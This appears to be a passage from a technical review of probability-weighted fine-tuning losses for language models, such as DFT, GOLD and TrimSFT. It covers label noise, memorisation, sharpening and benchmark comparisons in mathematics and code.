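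Later work has mostly tried to keep the noise tolerance without the slow learning. *Beyond Log Likelihood* matches the exponent to the model, and *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes mixing log loss back in when a model trained with a robust loss learns too little. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute the underfitting to the family's non-convex optimisation and propose a convex version. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for making a non-symmetric loss symmetric.

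The noise theorem assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over all classes. Under that assumption, a language model's loss would tolerate up to 99.999% wrong labels with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. But errors spread this way would be gibberish, while errors in real demonstrations are mostly plausible mistakes that many writers share. For errors that depend on the true class, the result from Ghosh and colleagues requires the right label to stay more common than each single wrong one. It also requires a model that achieves zero loss on clean data, a condition they call restrictive.

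The theorem also concerns averages over unlimited data. In a fine-tuning set, the worked solution that ends in 417 instead of 204 probably occurs once, with no copy of the problem that ends in 204. For that example alone, both $1-p$ and log loss are lowest when the model is certain of 417. Any protection against learning the error has to come from similar problems with correct answers, or from stopping training before the example's small gradient has had much effect.

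### When the minority is right

The two-way calculation also applies when the 30% of labels in the minority are correct. Suppose a set of correctly labeled medical records describes the same symptoms many times, and 70% of the patients had influenza while 30% had pneumonia. A model trained with log loss learns to predict influenza with 70% probability and pneumonia with 30%, while a model trained with $1-p$ learns to predict influenza with 100% probability. The noise theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that we get the model $1-p$ would have produced from clean data, and that model also predicts influenza every time.

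*Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) distinguishes strictly proper losses from robust ones. A strictly proper loss, such as log loss, has its minimum at the distribution of the labels it receives, including the noise, while noise doesn't change where a robust loss has its minimum. A loss can't have both properties, because a model that reproduces the true frequency of pneumonia will also reproduce the frequency of a labelling error. Deleting the minority labels is harmless if the task is to give the most likely answer, but harmful when the user needs the probabilities or a range of answers, or when the less common answer is better.

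### Rare examples in the long tail

A rare example can also be the only one of its kind, with no similar examples to contradict its label. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that such examples, rather than noise, are the main obstacle to accuracy in many datasets. Informally, the paper defines an algorithm as memorising an example's label if the trained model predicts that label but would be unlikely to if the example were removed from the training data. Image and text datasets often have a long tail of kinds that appear only once or twice, and according to the theory, a learner must memorise labels in this tail to achieve near-optimal accuracy.

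For example, suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, of which 2,000 are each the only example of their kind. If each of these kinds makes up one in 10,000 future inputs, together they make up 20%. Suppose also that a tenth of the 2,000 labels are wrong, and that a model that ignored these labels would guess right on 30% of inputs of these kinds. If a memorised label carries over to new inputs of the same kind, memorising raises accuracy on these inputs from 30% to 90%, which adds 12 percentage points to overall accuracy. Memorising lowers accuracy only if the labels on rare examples are right less often than the model's own guesses.

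That comparison is central to fine-tuning. A pretrained model may guess very accurately in a familiar subject, so a label that contradicts its guess is suspect. In an unfamiliar subject, its guesses are unreliable, and even a fairly noisy label is better.

*SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation research, notes that mislabelled samples and useful rare ones are statistically indistinguishable at training time. The evidence for the theory is reasonable but mostly comes from classification. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites support from image classification and language tasks, but warns that memorising hurts when the noise rate is high and that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to check the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help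 Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine memorised rare features in new ways, which would make rare examples useful for more than similar cases.

For an example with no competitor, the two losses have the same minimum, at $p=1$, so the probability weight delays learning the example but doesn't prevent it. Fine-tuning often makes only one to three passes over the data, however, so with a 19-fold delay, a token that starts at probability 0.01 may not be learned before training ends. More training would help here, but it makes things worse for the pneumonia patients.

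### Sharpening as a feedback loop

The loss $1-p$ drives the majority answer to certainty in the long run, and a recursion shows how it gets there. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, treat DFT as a series of rounds. In each round the current model supplies the weights, and training then fits the weighted data completely. If $p_n$ is the model after $n$ rounds, the next model is

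$$p_{n+1}(v) \propto p_{\text{data}}(v)\, p_n(v)$$

for every candidate token $v$ in a given context.

Suppose the data contain answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and the model starts with exactly these probabilities. The first round weights each answer's share of the data by its probability under the model, which gives $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ for A and $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ for B, so the refitted model gives A 69% and B 31%. The second round uses these new probabilities as weights, and $0.6 \times 0.69$ against $0.4 \times 0.31$ gives 77% and 23%. The third gives 84% and 16%. Each round multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, so A reaches 99% after ten rounds even though the data stay the same.

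Hu and colleagues prove that if one token is the most common in the data and the starting model gives it some probability, the process ends with all the probability on that token. The starting model affects only how long this takes. If it had given B a probability of 90% and A 10%, A would still overtake B in the sixth round.

In practice, DFT recomputes the weights after one small step on each batch, not after a complete round, so the recursion gives the limit but not how quickly training approaches it. In a short run, the starting model matters far more than the limit suggests. If the majority answer starts with probability 0.001, its average push is only about 0.0002, and training may well end before that probability rises much.

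In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) measured the loop in practice. They trained a model with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions and tracked its probabilities for the answer tokens of 64 held-out examples. The probabilities moved away from the pretrained model's early on, and the correlation between the two fell to around 0.8. They then sorted the tokens into five groups by their rank under the pretrained model. The median probability rose close to one in the groups that the pretrained model favoured and fell towards zero in the lowest group. These tokens came from held-out examples, so the concentration had spread beyond the training text.

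Ordinary SFT produced a weaker version of the same pattern, so some of the drift comes from fine-tuning itself. In their own runs, Hu and colleagues similarly found that DFT quickly raised the probability of the top token and moved furthest from the starting model, while SFT kept a broader distribution.

### Ways to interrupt the loop

The simplest remedy is to keep the importance weights fixed. Wang and colleagues compute them from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, and Hu and colleagues show that training then has a fixed target, proportional to the data's proportions times the frozen model's probabilities. If the data and the frozen model both split 60 to 40, the target is 69% to 31%, which is the result of the recursion's first round, and training goes no further.

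Weighting by a frozen copy of the pretrained model preserves the minority answer only if that model assigns it a reasonable probability. Suppose the data split 70 to 30, but the pretrained model gives the majority answer a probability of 0.99 and the minority answer 0.01. Multiplying each answer's share of the data by its pretrained probability gives 0.693 and 0.003, so after normalization the minority answer has a probability of only 0.4%.

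Freezing also stops a rare correct token from gaining weight as the model learns it. If its weight stays at 0.01, the token needs 100 times as much training as under SFT to reach a probability of 0.5, compared with 19 times under DFT. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weighting by raw probability can suppress updates that a specialised domain needs, and they offer a second version that selects tokens by cumulative probability.

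Their experiments support using the frozen copy rather than the live one, but not the idea that improbable tokens are mostly noise. On the medical questions, weighting by the frozen model's probabilities gave 35.8% accuracy, against 33.4% for SFT. Training on only the half of the tokens with the lowest probabilities under the frozen model gave 35.7%, while training on the most probable half gave 30.6%, below the untrained model's 31.4%. The improbable tokens evidently carried much of the useful information in the medical data. In maths, weighting by the frozen model's probabilities instead of the live model's raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's chance of getting at least one of 16 sampled answers right by 14.8 percentage points. One would expect such a gain from a less sharpened model, because its samples repeat one another less.

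Wang and colleagues also tested whether any frozen model would work as the reference. When they fine-tuned the reference with DFT before freezing it, 2,000 training examples were enough to substantially lower the final model's accuracy. With further fine-tuning of the reference, the results fell below those of live weights. So a fixed target is not enough, and the probabilities behind it must also be good.

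Hu and colleagues try to supply better weights by showing the frozen model the correct final answer before it scores each token. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies a token's ordinary weight by the factor by which the token makes the correct answer more likely. This improves on weighting by probability alone, because a rare but decisive step in a solution can gain weight. But the method relies on the answer key being correct. If the key lists 417 when the correct answer is 204, the same factor raises the weight of the tokens that lead to 417.

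The penalty that Zhu and colleagues add to DFT in anchored supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. They use it in the direction that grows without limit when the new model abandons a token the old one supported:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\right]$$

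With their setting of $\lambda = 0.05$ and a starting model that matches the data at 60 to 40, the example settles at about 91% to 9%. This is far from the original split, but B keeps some probability. The anchor does little for a rare new token, though, because it has no effect until the model has moved, and the token still begins with a weight of 0.01.

On medical questions, training with 10,000 examples lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy from 31.4% to 29.2% under DFT, but raised it to 42.0% under the anchored version. Adding the same kind of penalty to SFT gave only 31.0%, so the gain came from combining the penalty with DFT. The two-answer example does not explain this. The anchor did not help in maths with 30,000 examples, where DFT scored 27.7% and the anchored version 27.2%.

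### A theorem about good and uninformed starting models

Whether a weight of $p$ helps or hurts seems to depend on how good the starting model is. Li and colleagues measure success by the probability that a token sampled from the model is the true one, and compare how fast the loss $1-p$ and log loss raise it under gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps. They prove that, at the first instant, $1-p$ raises it at least as fast as log loss if the starting model is good, and at most as fast if the model is uninformed.

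The proof rests on a comparison between the token $\tilde y$ in the training data and the true token $y^*$, which differ when the label is wrong. For a loss $f$, the example raises the success rate at a speed of

$$-f'(p_{\tilde y})\, p_{\tilde y} \cdot p_{y^*}\, \langle e_{y^*} - p,\; e_{\tilde y} - p \rangle$$

The first part, $-f'(p_{\tilde y})\,p_{\tilde y}$, is the familiar weight, which is one for log loss and $p_{\tilde y}$ for the loss $1-p$. The inner product in angle brackets is positive if raising the training token's probability also raises the true token's probability, and negative if it lowers the true token's probability.

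Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives the true one a probability of 0.8. This case is simpler than the theorem's, but the mechanism is the same.

| | Log loss | Loss $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on a correct label | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| Speed on a wrong label | −0.256 | −0.051 |
| Average with no wrong labels | 0.064 | 0.051 |
| Average with 10% wrong labels | 0.032 | 0.041 |

Log loss is faster on clean data even though the model is already good, and the loss $1-p$ is faster only once more than about 6% of the labels are wrong. For a good starting model, the full theorem also requires the label noise rate to exceed a threshold, because log loss has the advantage on every correct label.

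Li and colleagues' own test on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fits this reading. The same models did better with log loss when the labels were clean and far better with $1-p$ when the labels contained errors. Li and colleagues classify the clean version as "model-weak" and the noisy version as "model-strong", although the models answered over 80% of the questions correctly before any fine-tuning. In this test, the categories separate clean labels from noisy ones.

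The other assumptions are demanding. An uninformed model spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. For a good model, the true token and the training token must have a combined probability of at least 0.55 in at least 70% of cases, and in some of these cases it must be below 0.95 so that the model still has something to learn. Each context has exactly one true token. A condition on the network's features, adopted for convenience, removes differences in how easily the parameters can change the logits.

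Li and colleagues checked the condition on good models and found that between 73% and 81% of the training tokens in their maths data had a probability above 0.55 under the four models they used. This makes the assumption plausible on average, but the theorem requires it to hold in every context.

The uninformed case is further from practice. If every token has the same probability, every example has the same weight, and the gradient of $1-p$ is the gradient of log loss divided by the vocabulary size. The AdamW optimiser that Li and colleagues use largely cancels this difference in scale. If log loss does better on unfamiliar tasks in real training, the reason probably lies in what happens after the start, once some tokens have gained probability and others haven't. A real model facing an unfamiliar task also doesn't give every token the same probability, and may be confident of the wrong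 one.

The theorem also assumes one true token per context, which leaves out the pneumonia patients. It counts every other token as an error, so it doesn't measure the harm of losing a legitimate alternative. The theorem shows that the quality of the model's guesses and the share of wrong labels both matter, but it isn't a general rule for choosing a loss.

### Do the weights matter in the long run?

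These effects all concern training that stops fairly early. With enough training, a large network can fit every example in its dataset, so it is less obvious that importance weights should matter.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with fixed weights by training a network to tell cats from dogs and weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data this effect had disappeared, even when they flipped 5% of the training labels. Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect, so the fading is specific to weights.

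The tail of the log loss explains this. Once the network classifies an example correctly, the loss is roughly $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the logit of the right class minus that of the other. Multiplying the loss by a weight $w$ gives $e^{-(m - \ln w)}$, so a weight of 1/256 has the same effect as adding 5.5 to the margin. This shift is large when margins are around 5. But the log loss never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the logits, and a shift of 5.5 makes little difference when margins are in the hundreds.

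Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, for linear models, if some boundary separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin. This holds for any weights that lie between $1/M$ and $M$ for some fixed $M$. The weights affect only the speed of training, which is faster when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights. On clean, separable data, a probability weight instead gives these examples the smallest weights. When no boundary separates the data, the weights permanently affect the solution.

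For language models, the fading effect of fixed weights is mostly a theoretical concern. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while fine-tuning usually takes three or four. They also found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Demonstrations are also often inseparable, because the same context can have several continuations. A model cannot give both A and B a probability near 1, so the 69-to-31 target of the frozen weights would remain however long training lasted.

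The effect of weights that change with the model need not fade during training, because nothing keeps those weights above a fixed minimum. Suppose that updates for other examples have driven a demonstrated token's probability down to one in a million. A fixed weight of 1/256 still gives the token an upward push of about 0.004. As the network fits the other examples, their pushes shrink, and this one eventually exceeds them. Under DFT the push is 0.000001, and it shrinks further if the probability falls. The token could still recover in principle, but that would take longer than any fine-tuning run.

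The difference comes from the lack of a minimum weight, not from the fact that the weights change during training. Xu and colleagues expect weights that a second model learns during training to eventually lose their effect too. The minimum weight that Pang and He built into GOLD would still allow the model to relearn a token it had forgotten.

### In what sense this is implicit regularisation

Implicit regularisation is a bias toward certain solutions that comes from the update rule rather than from a penalty in the objective. For example, when many boundaries fit the data, the loss can come arbitrarily close to zero with any of them, but gradient descent approaches the one with the widest margin.

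Much of the probability weight's effect is not implicit in this sense. When the data contain both A and B, the objective $1-p$ has its minimum at the more common answer, so minimising it produces the sharpening. The KL anchor is explicit regularisation. The delay in learning a rare example with no competing answer comes closer to the definition, because SFT and DFT then have the same minimum, and the models they train differ in what they have learned when training stops.

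On-policy reinforcement learning provides a stricter example. Suppose that answers A and B are both correct and receive a reward of 1, that C is wrong and receives 0, and that the policy starts at 50% A, 10% B and 40% C. The objective is the average reward, which doesn't depend on how probability is split between A and B. The average policy gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. At the start this is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$ for A and $0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.04$ for B. If training takes small steps directly on the logits, then by the time C has fallen to 1%, A has risen to 96% and B has dropped to 3%. B declines only because the policy produced it less often than A, which was equally correct.

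## Reweighted fine-tuning on familiar tasks

A probability weight should help most where the model's predictions are already good. For many open models, this includes competition mathematics and everyday programming. In experiments on fixed demonstrations, the weights greatly improve accuracy in mathematics. The reason is harder to establish because nobody running these experiments knew which tokens in the demonstrations were mistakes.

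### GOLD, an early version

Pang and He published GOLD in 2020 for tasks such as summarising news and translating German. They objected that SFT makes a model spread its probability over everything a person might have written, while a user sees and judges only one output. They were willing to give up variety for better individual outputs.

GOLD starts from a model that has had ordinary SFT on the task, so the task is already familiar. Training then continues on the same demonstrations, with the probability weight and its small minimum. On the task of writing a question that a given phrase would answer, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human reference, rose from 14.23 under SFT to 16.10 under GOLD. Crowd workers also preferred GOLD's outputs.

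But the best results combined the weight with a reward that gave more credit to a token when an SFT-trained model assigned high probability to it and the next few tokens. With the simplest reward, which adds nothing to the probability weight, BLEU on the question task reached only 14.96. On news summaries, the weight alone raised ROUGE-2, a similar overlap score, from 17.10 to 17.16, while using the better reward as well raised it to 17.81. The probability weight alone therefore accounts for less than half of the gain on questions and very little of the gain on summaries.

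The models also lost variety, as intended. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text, rose from 29 to 111 on the question task with the weight alone. Most held-out tokens had a loss near zero under GOLD, so the increase must come from a minority that the model gave almost no probability. Perplexity rose much less in BART, a model with large-scale pretraining, going from about 6 to about 8 with the reward that had given the best BLEU score.

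### DFT in mathematics and code

Wu and colleagues trained five base models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. They then sampled 16 answers to each problem in five benchmarks and averaged the accuracy.

| Base model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
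| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT on 100,000 worked solutions added two points and DFT added almost 16. SFT sometimes lowered scores on the harder benchmarks. On Olympiad Bench, the same model's score fell from 15.88 to 12.63 with SFT but rose to 27.08 with DFT. DFT's gains in points were largest on the Qwen models, but its proportional advantage over SFT was more even, with scores 1.4 to 1.9 times as high on all five models.

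DFT also worked quickly, passing SFT's best final accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B within 10 to 20 steps, or at most about 5,000 examples at 256 per step. A model is unlikely to learn that much new mathematics from 5,000 solutions, so DFT was probably making better use of what the model had learned in pretraining.

The gains in code were smaller. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored responses, and trained on the best response to each. On a benchmark covering eight programming languages, DFT beat SFT by 2.7 points on Qwen2.5-3B, 2.6 on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 4.7 on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The 7B model scored 57.76 before training, 57.62 after SFT and 62.30 after DFT. On maths problems with pictures, DFT beat SFT by 0.4 to 1.9 points. DFT did worse than SFT on factual questions, and Wu and colleagues say it isn't a universal replacement for SFT.

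They also compared three ways of applying the weight on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Weighting each solution by its whole-sequence probability gave 15.75, slightly below the untrained model. Weighting by the geometric mean of the token probabilities gave 17.21, slightly below SFT. This mean differs little between solutions, so that version is nearly the same as SFT. Token-level weighting gave 31.58. DFT's gain evidently comes from shifting weight between tokens of the same solution, and little of it from favoring typical solutions over unusual ones.

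### Dropping the improbable tokens

DFT changes the weight of every token, so its results don't show which changes matter. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li and colleagues separated the effects of these changes by training on NuminaMath with log loss, with a loss of $-p$ (which has the same gradient as DFT), and with log loss restricted to tokens whose probability was at least 0.2.

| Base model | Log loss | Log loss, tokens at 0.2 or above | Loss $-p$ |
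|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

The cut-off works about as well as the graded weight. Under $-p$, a token with probability 0.9 has three times the weight of a token with probability 0.3, while under the cut-off both have a weight of one. Since the results are so close, this difference can't matter much. It seems to be enough that both methods give the most improbable tokens little or no influence.

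A second test by Li and colleagues points the same way. They ranked the training tokens by their probability under the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then trained only on tokens above or below a chosen percentile. Most of the shortfall of ordinary SFT came from the least probable tenth of tokens. (Rare tokens supply much of the push under SFT, so this is less surprising than it sounds.)

Surprisingly, training on only the most probable tenth of tokens gave the strongest improvement with every loss tested, well above SFT on the full data. The untrained model must already have predicted these tokens with near certainty, so they contain almost no information it lacked. Raising the exponent of the weight had a similar effect. Accuracy peaked near the ordinary probability weight $p$ and stayed about as high with $p^{10}$, under which a token with probability 0.5 counts about a thousandth as much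 as one with probability 1.

### Trimming both ends

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, argue that training should ignore the most certain tokens too, because the model has nothing left to learn from them. Their method, TrimSFT, uses the logit gap $\Delta_t$, which is the training token's logit minus the logit of its strongest rival. The weight is a bell curve around a chosen gap $m$ with width $\tau$:

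$$w_t = \exp\left(-\frac{(\Delta_t - m)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

The main setting is $m = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.8$. A token has full weight when it is about 4.5 times as likely as its rival, and a weight of 0.17 when the two are equally likely. The weight is below 0.0001 if the rival is seven times as likely as the token, or if the token is 150 times as likely as the rival. This setting downweights rare tokens much more than DFT does.

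With 20,000 NuminaMath examples, TrimSFT beat SFT on all six models tested and DFT on five. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average scores were 15.47 for SFT, 29.30 for DFT and 31.77 for TrimSFT. TrimSFT beat DFT by less than a point on four others and fell just short of it on DeepSeekMath-7B.

Jia and colleagues then trimmed one end at a time. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems, trimming only the hard tokens gave a score of 65.98, against 62.80 for trimming both ends with the same $m$ and $\tau$. Trimming only the easy tokens gave 28.75, far below the 40.02 of ordinary SFT. Focal loss, which also concentrates training on improbable tokens, lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 14.63 before training to 3.27. So the benefit comes mainly from trimming the hard tokens, as Jia and colleagues conclude.

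The case for trimming the easy end is weak. It rests largely on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, where trimming both ends scored 12.07 and trimming only the hard end scored 7.51. With eight samples per problem, that is 29 correct answers out of 240 against 18. The best average in the published sweeps, 33.10, came from centring a narrow curve at $m = 6$, where the training token is about 400 times as likely as its rival, even though the method was supposed to leave such tokens out. In one sweep, the average rose or fell by two to four points between neighbouring values of $m$ with no clear trend, so a lead of one or two points over DFT is hard to distinguish from chance.

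### Are the improbable tokens errors?

Li and colleagues conclude that, for a strong model, improbable tokens act "primarily as noise". But they had no labels showing which tokens were wrong. They inferred that the tokens were noise because accuracy rose when those tokens lost influence, but accuracy could rise for other reasons.

Wrong answers are unlikely to be the main cause, since most of DFT's advantage remained on data with few of them. Wu and colleagues repeated their comparison on about 45,000 prompts from OpenR1-Math, with solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, after a checker had removed the incorrect ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 29.16 with SFT and 38.19 with DFT. This nine-point gap is smaller than the 13.6 points on NuminaMath, so errors may explain some of the original gap. Checking final answers also misses some faulty steps.

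Wording looks like a better explanation than errors. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens with the lowest probability after DFT were mostly connectives and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. The writer of a correct solution could have used a full stop instead of a comma, but SFT trains the model to copy the comma. The benchmarks grade only the final answer, so the model gets no credit for copying it.

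Jia and colleagues measured where the training signal goes by sorting about 40,000 response tokens into four groups.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of SFT gradient | Share of TrimSFT gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 15% | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematical symbols | 22% | 16% | 23% |
| Reasoning connectives | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| Everything else | 61% | 76% | 66% |

Under SFT, three quarters of the gradient comes from the "everything else" group, which presumably consists mostly of ordinary words. TrimSFT moderately shifts some of the gradient towards numbers and symbols. The categories are crude, however, since a word such as "suppose" may be interchangeable phrasing or may introduce the idea that solves the problem.

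Gu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should SFT Learn?*, try to identify the improbable tokens that are worth learning. Their method, CIG-SFT, computes each token's probability under the frozen starting model twice, with and without the problem, and gives more weight to tokens that the problem makes much more likely. For example, a token with a probability of 0.01 with the problem and 0.0001 without it gets an initial weight of about 0.04, four times its weight under DFT. If the probability is 0.01 either way, as for an odd turn of phrase, the weight is zero.

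On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this method scored 31.5, against 26.3 for DFT in the same experiment. That suggests some improbable tokens are worth learning even in a familiar subject. However, weighting by the frozen model's probability alone, as Wang and colleagues do, scored 30.3, so the extra signal added only 1.2 points, compared with 2.7 on the 7B model.

### How much of the gain is sharpening?

The usual way of measuring accuracy gives sharpened models higher scores. Wu and colleagues, Jia and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which means each token is drawn with exactly the probability the model gives it. At that setting, an occasional improbable token can ruin a solution. If each of 300 tokens has a 0.2% chance of being an error that ruins the solution, the model succeeds 55% of the time. Halving that chance raises the success rate to 74% without the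 model learning any new mathematics.

GOLD's lead over SFT on question writing was 1.9 BLEU points when the models always chose the most probable token (greedy decoding) and 5.3 points when they sampled from the 20 most probable tokens. The SFT model did much worse with sampling than with greedy decoding, while the GOLD model's score hardly changed. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) reports greedy accuracy for this reason, since rescaling the temperature never changes which token is the most probable. The GOLD comparison suggests sharpening explains a large part of the gain with sampling, but the greedy lead shows that something else improved as well.

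Wu and colleagues also sampled four answers to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before fine-tuning and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers scored 23.97 and DFT scored 35.43, a lead of 11.5 points that was nearly as large as on NuminaMath. Wrong answers and unfamiliar wording can explain very little of this lead, because the model had written every demonstration itself and a checker had approved every final answer. On such data, a probability weight mainly concentrates the model further on what it already tends to write. This sharpening alone can therefore probably produce a gap of this size at temperature 1.0.

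Gu and colleagues give the most useful numbers on what sharpening costs. They report the average accuracy of 16 samples per problem and also the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16, known as pass@16. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 55.6 |
| SFT | 19.7 | 49.4 |
| DFT | 31.7 | 51.1 |
| Weights from the frozen starting model | 35.8 | 62.5 |
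| CIG-SFT | 38.5 | 63.5 |

DFT nearly doubled the average score but reduced the share of problems that the model could solve in 16 attempts (pass@16). On AIME 2024, the average rose from 8.5 to 11.7, while the number of problems with at least one correct answer fell from 14 to 7 out of 30. DFT mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. SFT reduced pass@16 even more, so the drop is not a reason to return to uniform weights. Using a frozen reference raised both measures, so probability weights don't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

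*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found weaker narrowing when it compared the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after several kinds of fine-tuning. DFT lowered entropy more often than the other methods did, but the differences were modest and varied by benchmark.

### Reruns and tuned baselines

The advantage in mathematics has held up well in later work. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a sixth benchmark in the average of Gu and colleagues:

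| Experiment | Untrained | SFT | DFT or loss $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Li and colleagues, *Beyond Log Likelihood* | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.8 |
| Jia and colleagues | 14.6 | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| Gu and colleagues | 16.5 | 13.8 | 26.3 |

The four runs came from separate teams, and the smallest gap is 12.5 points. But they all used the same model and the same source of demonstrations, so they are not fully independent. SFT on this data is also an easy baseline to beat, because it barely helps the model and in one case harms it.

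A badly chosen learning rate could also make SFT look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues tried four rates between 0.00001 and 0.0002 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and DFT outperformed SFT at each. They also varied the batch size from 32 to 256, which had little effect on either method. DFT isn't just SFT with smaller steps, because Gu and colleagues found that its average weight during training was between 0.80 and 0.86, so most tokens keep nearly all of their influence. These results are decent evidence that the learning rate doesn't explain DFT's advantage, but only for one model on one dataset. Wu and colleagues report a single rate for each of their other models, and Jia and colleagues used one rate throughout.

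DFT did less well in reruns on code, where it doesn't reliably improve on ordinary fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li and colleagues compared the two methods using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. DFT led by 2.6 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but trailed by 1.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 5.7 on Qwen3-4B-Base, where it barely improved on the model before fine-tuning. LoRA probably doesn't explain the weak results, since Wu and colleagues got their usual large gain in mathematics with it. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 10,000 code examples and found DFT ahead of ordinary fine-tuning by 1.4 points.

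Model size also seems to matter. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, the advantage of $-p$ in mathematics grew as Qwen2.5 models went from 3 to 32 billion parameters. On general instructions, the smallest of three models did better with log loss, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did better with $-p$. This fits the idea that the weights help when the model's predictions are good. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the benefit also depends on the data. In controlled synthetic tasks, DFT had a smaller gap between training and test performance than SFT and could outperform SFT when the data were too hard for the number of examples available, but it struggled to fit highly complex data.

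Several newer methods keep the low weight on very improbable tokens but soften it. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, start from the idea that the ideal weight would compare the model's confidence in a token with the demonstrator's. Since the demonstrator's confidence is unknown, they replace it with a constant of 0.93, and the weight becomes

$$w(p) = p\left[\ln\frac{0.93}{0.07} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

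with negative values set to zero. The weight peaks for tokens with a probability a little above one half. A token at 0.01 has about 6% of the weight of a token at 0.5, compared with 2% under DFT, and a token above 0.93 has none. Sabbaghi and colleagues report higher accuracy than SFT and DFT in mathematics and code. Their success, like that of TrimSFT, is hard to square with the finding that the most certain tokens are the best ones to train on. The simplest reading is that many weightings work in mathematics as long as they keep the least probable tokens from dominating.

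### Judging fine-tuning by what follows

Developers often fine-tune models to prepare them for reinforcement learning, so accuracy straight after fine-tuning may be the wrong measure. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on logic puzzles with different losses, then applying the same GRPO reinforcement learning to all of them. The rankings changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, log loss restricted to probable tokens, the kind of cut-off that worked well in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, gave the best accuracy before reinforcement learning and the worst afterwards, below ordinary SFT.

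The paper proposes a different weight, called PEAR, which uses an importance ratio with a real behaviour policy. The demonstrations are verified solutions by the open model Qwen3-8B, so the researchers can compute the true ratio $\Delta_j$ for every token. The weight of token $t$ is then the product of the ratios of the tokens that come after it, where $T$ is the length of the solution:

$$G_t = \gamma^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \Delta_j$$

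The discount $\gamma$ is 0.999. PEAR differs greatly from DFT because a token's weight excludes its own ratio. A solution's opening step keeps its weight even if the model would rarely take it, as long as the model would probably write everything that follows. A common word loses weight if the model would hardly ever write the text after it. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, so a step is useful only if the model can continue from it successfully. GOLD's better rewards also depended on later tokens, but only the next few.

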